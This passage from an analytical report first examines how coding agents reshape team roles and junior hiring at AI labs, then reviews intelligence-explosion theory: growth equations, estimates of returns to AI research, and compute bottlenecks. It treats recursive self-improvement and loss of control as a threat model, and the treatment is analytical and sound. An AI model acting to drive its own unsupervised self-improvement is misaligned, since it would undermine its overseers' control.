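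Jobs on her team overlap more than they did. Product managers write code, and engineers do some of the design. In June, Cherny wrote that he saw five informal roles in how people on the team behave. The Business Engineer lists them as prototyper, builder, sweeper, grower and maintainer. They don't match job titles, so one designer might be a prototyper and another a sweeper.

Teams still need specialists. Cherny said in January that his team hired mostly generalists, according to Fortune (2026). But Fung found that the team lacked people with the deep knowledge of computer systems needed to build a web version of Claude Code. She now looks for them as well as for people with a strong sense of what makes a good product. Some staff in the 2025 study planned to specialise further because they expected to need it to review AI's work properly.

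These changes are documented for only one product team at each lab, and both teams build coding agents or products that depend on them. This evidence doesn't establish that teams across Anthropic or OpenAI have become smaller or lost managers.

Executives have predicted much larger changes. In February 2026, Cherny said that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it (Fortune, 2026). In June, Fung still described her staff as engineers, product managers and designers, even though their work overlapped.

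Cherny also told Platformer that there would be 100 times more engineers than today, though under another name. He was counting everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. That would already include business staff at OpenAI who use Codex to write small programs, so the prediction could come true without many more people whose main job is building software.

Anthropic predicted in a June 2026 essay that once Claude's code was as good as people's, they would stop writing code and only review it. OpenAI's experiment suggests that they may soon stop reviewing it too. Anthropic also claimed that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one. By Amdahl's law, that would require agents to take over at least 90% of the company's work.

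## Hiring of junior staff

New engineers on Anthropic's Claude Code team now contribute real code in their first week, but junior staff make up a shrinking share of the company's hires. They fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which describes the company's October study of its own workforce. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

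### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, as Shibu reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company tripled in size in a year, so a smaller junior share needn't mean fewer junior employees. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over about the same time. For every 100 technical employees at the start, there would then be about 275 at the end:

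100 × 3 × 56 / 61 ≈ 275

If 21 of the first 100 employees and 14% of the later 275 were junior, the number of junior employees rose from 21 to about 39. The number of juniors hired each year may still have fallen. Their share of technical hires dropped by two-thirds, so the number hired fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled.

The study attributes the decline in demand for junior staff to AI. Engineering and research teams began to discuss the decline in January 2026, and by April they had made junior hiring a lower priority. When the company surveyed managers that month, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering reported that AI had reduced their hiring.

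Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the number of junior staff at Anthropic grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Anthropic's growing wealth and reputation can't easily explain this difference, since all the jobs are at the same company. However, teams with complex work may have preferred experienced people even without Claude.

Some of the company-wide fall probably has other causes. The comparison starts in early 2025, long before managers began talking about needing fewer juniors. Anthropic was also becoming a very popular employer, so it could be choosier. In August 2025 it was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI and 1.17 at Google, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

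Large technology companies had been hiring fewer junior staff for years. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, found that new graduates made up only 7% of these companies' hires. The number of graduates hired was down 25% from 2023 and more than 50% from 2019, so it had already fallen by about a third between 2019 and 2023, before coding agents such as Claude Code existed.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that sells agents benefits if investors believe agents can do the work of new employees. But the study also gives critics of AI a clear example of lost opportunities for graduates, which a company is unlikely to invent to improve its image.

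### What the labs ask for in job postings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a similar breakdown of their hires by seniority. Their job postings give some indication of whom they want, but a company may hire ten people from one posting or none.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found in March 2026 that sales and related work had become the largest category of open roles at both Anthropic (31%) and OpenAI (28%). Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, of which only about 50 were in research. The fastest-growing roles included engineers who help customers use AI. Much of the growth at these companies is therefore in jobs that a new graduate in machine learning might not consider.

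In June 2026, postings for technical jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI asked for a minimum of 5.5 years of experience on average. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares them with postings at six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, where the average was 1.6 years. The size of the gap depends on how postings that give no number are counted, and the article's notes are inconsistent about this. According to one note, they are counted as asking for no experience. According to another, they are left out unless they are for campus recruitment. Among postings that state a number, the averages are 5.5 and 3.4 years, a smaller but more reliable difference.

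Nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' open engineering roles were for campus recruitment. ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company "hires on ability, not experience". The Chinese government also pushes universities to find jobs for their graduates. Wu and colleagues think hiring in this way might be illegal in the United States.

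Five of the six Chinese companies were recruiting people to work on coding or coding agents, so they know what agents can do, yet they still want beginners. This suggests a lab's use of agents doesn't by itself determine how many juniors it hires. But the postings come from a single day, so they don't show whether American labs asked for less experience before they had agents, or whether Chinese labs are starting to ask for more.

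A stated minimum level of experience also doesn't rule out every beginner. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run temporary paid programmes open to newcomers to AI research, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Residency. Participants may not appear in figures for permanent hires.

### What Anthropic's leaders have said

Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Albergotti, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, 2025). In May 2026 he described a more hopeful possibility, in which AI takes over 90% of a job and people become ten times as productive by spending all their time on the other 10%. In June he said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Fortune (2026). A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author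 of the October study, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* explains that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work.

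Anthropic's hiring is closer to Clark's statement than to Amodei's prediction. The company has shifted towards hiring experienced people, but about one in eleven of its technical hires is still junior, and it probably has more junior staff than before. The headline on Clark's interview is therefore exaggerated.

### A hiring test that Claude learned to pass

Agents have also made it harder to tell which applicants are good. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 people have taken Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on AI chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how he designed the test and then had to replace it twice.

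Applicants received a slow program and a simulated chip, and had four hours to make the program run in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could do several operations at once, but the program did them one after another, so there were many ways to improve it. Applicants were free to use AI, as they would be at work.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had handed the whole test to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outscored almost all of them. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and used it as the start of a second version of the test, with a two-hour limit. The second version worked for several months.

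Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark of the second version in under an hour. It stopped there, concluding, as most people did, that the chip's memory couldn't deliver data any faster. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had used an earlier Claude model heavily.

Some colleagues suggested that Hume ban applicants from using AI. He refused because the ban would be hard to enforce and because applicants would use AI on the job. Others wanted to require a much better score than Claude's. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be far ahead, so an applicant's best strategy might be to watch Claude work.

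Hume first tried a harder problem based on his own work at Anthropic. Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers have written about similar problems. He then made puzzles that use a tiny, restricted set of instructions, unlike anything in ordinary programming. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the one he tried it on. Applicants get no debugging tools and have to decide whether to build some, and they may use AI to do so.

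The new test is less like the job. Hume reports that early scores match the quality of applicants' past work, but that is a limited check. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since he wrote about the test in January 2026. People could still beat Claude on the original problem with unlimited time, but few applicants would spend weeks on a hiring test.

Several of the best engineers on Anthropic's performance engineering team came straight from undergraduate study, and Anthropic hired them because their test results made up for their lack of experience. If no short test can separate a talented beginner from someone who delegates everything to Claude, employers have more reason to rely on work history, which beginners don't have. Wallstreetcn reports that performance engineering is also among the jobs in which demand for juniors fell most. One employee said the team's needs had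 changed almost overnight.

Other hiring at Anthropic has changed less. In 2024, managers mentioned an applicant's record with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs and 7% for other jobs. By 2026, the share had tripled for technical jobs and quadrupled for other jobs. Managers also wrote more about autonomy and judgment in technical applicants and less about specialist knowledge. Beginners might benefit from the lower emphasis on specialist knowledge, but good judgment is hard for them to prove.

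### Whether agents replace beginners or help them

Companies have traditionally given new engineers small, well-specified tasks, such as fixing a bug that someone has already located. Agents do these tasks well and in minutes, so a senior engineer will usually get one done sooner by giving it to an agent than to a beginner. OpenAI named its first target for automated research after a junior position, the intern.

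Agents can make beginners useful much sooner. Someone who would have spent months learning a company's code can ask Claude how it works. Companies may also want more people to direct agents if agents make each person more valuable. At Anthropic, Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to reply, which suggests that the company could use more people.

Amodei's example of the remaining 10% shows where the two arguments diverge. If AI takes over 90% of an engineer's job, the rest is deciding what to build and noticing when the result is wrong. An experienced engineer can then do ten times as much of this remaining work, but a beginner may have been hired for the work AI now does. Agents raise demand for beginners only if beginners can do a good part of the remaining work.

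Anthropic's business staff show that people without technical training can do some coding work with agents. Their coding sessions with agents rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, Financial Express reports, and one sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. But the study gives this as one reason technical staff now make up a smaller share of the company. The agent helped a sales representative who knew exactly what the dashboard was for, and the work might otherwise have gone to a junior programmer.

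### The pipeline problem

Bohnsack's *The Quiet Displacement* describes how juniors in many organisations gradually develop the judgment they need for senior work by doing the groundwork. If agents do the groundwork instead, companies may save money now but later have too few people who can supervise the agents. The decline in mentoring at Anthropic could make this worse.

If companies hired fewer beginners, the resulting shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers and loses ten a year. Beginners need five years to become senior, and half of them leave before then, so the company has to hire 20 beginners a year to keep its senior staff at 100. If it cuts this to seven, the number of senior engineers stays the same for five years, because earlier recruits are still moving up. After that, the company gains three or four senior engineers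 a year while losing ten.

A single company can fill the gap by hiring from others, as the labs already do. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, found that Google and Meta were the two largest sources of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies paid for much of the recruits' training. If they cut junior hiring as well, companies will compete for a shrinking group of trained staff, and each will still have little reason to train beginners who may leave for a competitor. IO+ warns of a critical skills shortage in the coming decade.

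A lab that stops training beginners may run short of senior engineers in the 2030s, if companies still need them then. If agents acquire good judgment within five years, the lab will have lost little. Its leaders may expect this, but they would be taking a risk, since they can't quickly produce experienced people if agents improve more slowly than they hope. The graduates they didn't hire lose out in either case.

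### Young workers on US payrolls

The best-known evidence from outside the labs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appeared in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

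Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore about 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace with the others:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left or lost their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. Young people also lost ground in jobs based on knowledge that can be written down, while experienced people gained in jobs that depend on practice. These patterns fit the argument that agents take over beginners' tasks.

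But total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. Anthropic's March 2026 study of the US labour market likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment but some signs of slower hiring of young people into exposed jobs. Young people who can't get these jobs may take other work or stay in education, so they may not be counted as unemployed.

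Critics of the payroll study suggest that rising interest rates caused the decline, since software companies expanded when borrowing was cheap and cut back afterwards. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

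A stronger objection is that some of the differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Another is that the gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

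The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the exact method. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their latest revision, from August 2026, strengthens the evidence that young workers are falling behind, but not the evidence about why. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the main figures every month.

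### Why the labs may differ from the wider economy

A version of the same calculation can be applied to Anthropic. If its junior technical staff had grown as fast as the rest of its technical staff, there would have been 21 juniors for every 79 others, but there are 14 for every 86:

(14 / 86) / (21 / 79) ≈ 0.61

The number of junior staff is therefore about 39% below what it would otherwise be, twice the gap in the payroll study. But the payroll study compares young people in different occupations, while this figure compares ranks within one company. A 24-year-old at Anthropic may hold a senior position, and a junior employee who is promoted leaves the junior count even though nobody has lost an opportunity.

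The payroll study also provides little evidence about companies like Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and so probably wasn't in the main sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that entered or left the data, but they caution that ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

The effect of cutting the junior share of staff depends on how fast a company is growing. If the share falls by a third, a company that triples in size still employs twice as many juniors as before, while one that stays the same size employs a third fewer. A growing company like Anthropic also has more jobs into which it can move people whose work Claude takes over. Anthropic employees who had been there at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

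Moving existing staff does not help people who never got a job. The Anthropic study makes this point in a passage quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, and calls on governments to provide retraining and income support.

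## What an intelligence explosion requires

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that once a machine could design machines better than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers asked what would happen if each improvement were harder to find than the last, and recent work has expressed that question as an equation.

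### Good's argument, step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines will be better designers in turn, and will design better machines again.
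4. Machine intelligence will therefore explode.

Step 1 was a forecast that Good thought would probably come true before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but the later steps don't depend on it. Step 2 follows from the definition. Good left step 3 unstated and called the explosion unquestionable. He also thought the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, though Vernor Vinge quoted it in his essay *The coming technological singularity*.

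In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the assumption that takes the argument from step 3 to step 4. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, as in step 3, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. If each machine were 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original designer.

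Chalmers supported the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example can't show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

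Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Any ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability could explode, and programming might be one such ability. Other abilities would grow with it only if they were linked to it. An explosion could therefore begin with a system that is good at improving AI but worse than people at most things, and it might produce much better programs without much better judgment.

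### From intelligence to returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve AI.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor this average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

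The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how large each gain is and how long it takes to arrive. If a lab finds a better training method but needs six months to train a model with it, the new model can't help with research until that training is finished.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are low because many problems need exponentially more computing power for each further gain. In an "intelligence combustion", AI makes the world economy grow faster, but gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly by rewriting its own software. As evidence for high returns, he noted that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence about software, because evolution and AI research are very different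 processes. Yudkowsky wanted people to state their assumptions about returns formally, so that evidence could rule some of them out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a "crossover" after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, a more intelligent AI would supply more optimization power. If recalcitrance stayed constant and optimization power grew in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would grow exponentially. If recalcitrance fell, growth would be faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is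 a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom based his case for falling recalcitrance partly on Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He assumed that chip designers had achieved this with roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's example, but an explosion could still happen if AI increases research effort faster than the research gets harder.

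Thorstad also objected that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. He challenged defenders of the intelligence explosion idea to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's later time horizon measure does grow exponentially. But Chalmers had already pointed out that almost any measure can be rescaled so that an explosion disappears, for example by taking its logarithm. Recent models mostly avoid this problem by measuring how much computing power a given result requires.

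### The growth equation

Economists have long used an equation for technological progress in which ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and several other recent works apply a version of it to AI:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software. If new methods let a lab get the same result with half the computing power, A has doubled. R is research effort, which can be measured by the number of researchers, for example. The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises over a given period, such as a month.

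The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up with more research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 29% more slowly each time A doubles (2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71).

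Now suppose AI does all the research and the lab gets no new chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so R doubles too. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if and only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

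The table works through two cases with β = 0.5, and assumes for illustration that the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

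With r = 1.2, the doublings shorten fast enough that A would become infinite after about seven and a half years. That can't happen, because every program needs some computing to do useful work. At some point software would approach the best possible on the chips, and progress would slow.

With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within a decade. The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also estimate how much progress would speed up when AI first took over all the research, and how far software is from its limits. If research immediately became ten times faster, the first doubling in the table would take 18 days instead of six months, and the thousandfold improvement would take about ten months even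 with r = 0.7. Many people would call that an explosion, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio from the past. For A to grow at a steady rate, the extra effort has to make up exactly for the harder problems. This means that:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If software efficiency doubles twice in the time it takes the number of researchers to double once, r is 2.

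Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered evidence on the growth of A. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For systems that play the board game Go, it halved every four months. Epoch AI estimated that it halved every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months because that estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so r was probably above 1.

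Researchers associated with Epoch AI have made several estimates. A 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used computer chess, which has decades of data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at language models and computer vision. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected these figures and added a new one, based mainly on how quickly models are getting cheaper to run.

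| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

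Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also aren't independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that, like Eth and Davidson's report, it draws heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The agreement between the two is therefore weaker support than it looks.

Measuring R by the number of researchers also leaves out the labs' computing power, which grew over these years and which researchers used to run more and larger experiments. If the added computing power produced some of the progress, dividing all of the progress by the growth in staff overestimates r for a situation in which computing power stays fixed.

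Researchers disagree even more about the growth of A. In one of the studies that Tadepalli uses, Gundlach and colleagues retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model, which leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year, that didn't depend on size. Staff numbers at frontier labs have more than doubled each year since late 2022, so if only the 9% counted, r would be about 0.1.

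This is probably too pessimistic. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that work well on models of the size it can already train. But the study gives a reason to doubt that software would have improved as quickly if labs hadn't kept building larger models.

### What happens if experiments are the limit

The condition r > 1 assumes that research needs only thinking, so that twice as many AI researchers always means twice as much research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce with the same chips may not be able to test any more ideas.

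Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is close to 0, the inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions, as in a recipe where more flour is little use without more eggs. When σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose researchers' work initially accounts for a third of the value of a lab's research inputs and computing power for two-thirds. If the researchers' work then grows tenfold, research effort rises by these amounts:

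- not at all if σ is 0
- 2.2-fold if σ is 1 (10^(1/3))
- fourfold if the inputs can replace each other perfectly (10 × 1/3 + 2/3)

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is a first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, computing power and researchers' work are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips needn't stop an explosion. The alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power that frontier experiments need. Its estimate of σ is about 0, which means that extra research work achieves little without more chips.

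To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a lab has 100 times as many chips as it had a few years ago, but its latest model also takes 100 times as much computing to train. Each researcher has far more computing power, but the lab can run only as many experiments on full-sized models as before. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the number of chips is the right measure. If some problems appear only in full-sized models, the number of full-sized experiments is closer to the truth.

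Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data, particularly on research computing and wages. More data of the same kind might narrow the estimates without settling which model to use. To settle that, researchers would have to find out how often results from small experiments fail to carry over to large ones. In one discouraging example, a training method that Anthropic's agents tested on Claude Sonnet 4 worked much less well than it had on small models.

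Ho and Whitfill considered the middle case, in which σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of about two-thirds. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research effort by only about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. This divides the effective value of r by three. Their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.63, and only the very top of its range would stay above 1. Progress would accelerate only if λ/β were greater than 3.

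The weight of two-thirds matters a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, for technology in general, thinking should have a weight of about 0.7 instead of a third, because labour accounts for around 70% of US spending on research and development. A lower weight for thinking is more realistic for AI labs, because they spend a far larger share of their money on chips than most employers of researchers spend on equipment.

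Eth and Davidson think labs could find ways around the limit. Better software makes AI researchers more productive and also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a lab could run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs could also become shorter, so new models could start helping with research sooner. Both have happened before. But a lab usually uses these gains to train a better model, which then becomes the new standard for experiments. If it had to test every idea on its latest model, it might never be able to run many more experiments at once.

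AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests needed less chip time than the best human expert, which is direct evidence that good judgment can replace some computing power. The advantage might be smaller on research that needs full-sized models, and it is unclear how many experiments judgment can replace. Even a perfect researcher would have to run some, since nobody can work out in advance everything a large model will do.

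In practice, labs would keep buying chips while AI took over the research. More chips would speed up progress even if research alone couldn't. But manufacturers need years to build new factories, so this growth would probably be slower than a feedback loop that relies only on software improvements.

### A 2026 model with two thresholds

The simple equation also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, points out that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power.

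An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone let AI finish its own tasks ever faster, but people still limit the pace of the remaining work, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but a fixed number of AI researchers must do them all.

Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks they are based on. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half of a lab's research, they would do about 20% of it after one doubling and 8% after two. However, METR chose its tasks to test models, so their lengths may not match those of a lab's real work.

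With the most likely values, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research about 11-fold. For progress to accelerate, both must at least double each time effort doubles. Efficiency barely meets that requirement, while capability, as measured by the ceiling, easily exceeds it.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

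| Result | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The draws are more useful for comparing the inputs, and the rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

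Faster growth in time horizons would therefore hardly change the result. Tadepalli assumed that they double every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. METR's newer figure of about 3.6 months is a little faster, but capability already improves fast enough in most of the draws. Slower growth wouldn't change much either, because at the most likely values time horizons could grow at less than a third of the assumed rate and capability would still improve fast enough. By contrast, a fall of about 6% in efficiency progress would prevent an explosion.

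The model doesn't settle the dispute over computing power, because it counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. If experiments are the main limit, 49% is too high. The model also assumes that AI never takes over all of the research, and it represents AI becoming much better than any person at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

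Other economists have begun to model different parts of the problem. Tadepalli, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research to picking apples, in which AI can reach only up to a certain height, and assume that AI labour is plentiful. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a feedback loop across the whole economy, of which AI research is only one part.

### Four conditions that researchers can test

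A self-sustaining intelligence explosion in software requires all of the following conditions at the same time. Each suggests something a lab could measure.

1. AI does the tasks that limit progress. The share of all work that agents do is a poor guide to this. A lab could instead record what its most important projects were waiting for each week, and whether a person or an agent dealt with it.
2. The gains feed into the next system. Researchers would have to trace an improvement from the agent that found it to a better or cheaper model, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time, and then show that the new model finds improvements faster. The time this takes matters as well as the size of the gain.
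3. Returns stay high enough. Software efficiency would have to double in less and less time without a matching increase in staff or chips. A few quick doublings wouldn't be enough, since a one-off gain from automation can look the same at first. Labs already have much of the data needed to estimate r for their own models, including how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score and how much research effort went into reducing it.
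4. Computing power doesn't hold back the research. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their progress depends on them. A lab could do the reverse with agents by keeping some teams' chips fixed and giving them several times as many agents. If these teams made hardly any more progress than the others, more AI researchers alone wouldn't produce an explosion.

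## Whether the labs are already in such a loop

Google DeepMind's head credits recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains. Anthropic says it hasn't reached recursive self-improvement, although Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. The two companies use the term differently, so both statements can be true. The harder dispute is whether the help AI already gives will keep speeding up progress.

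### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

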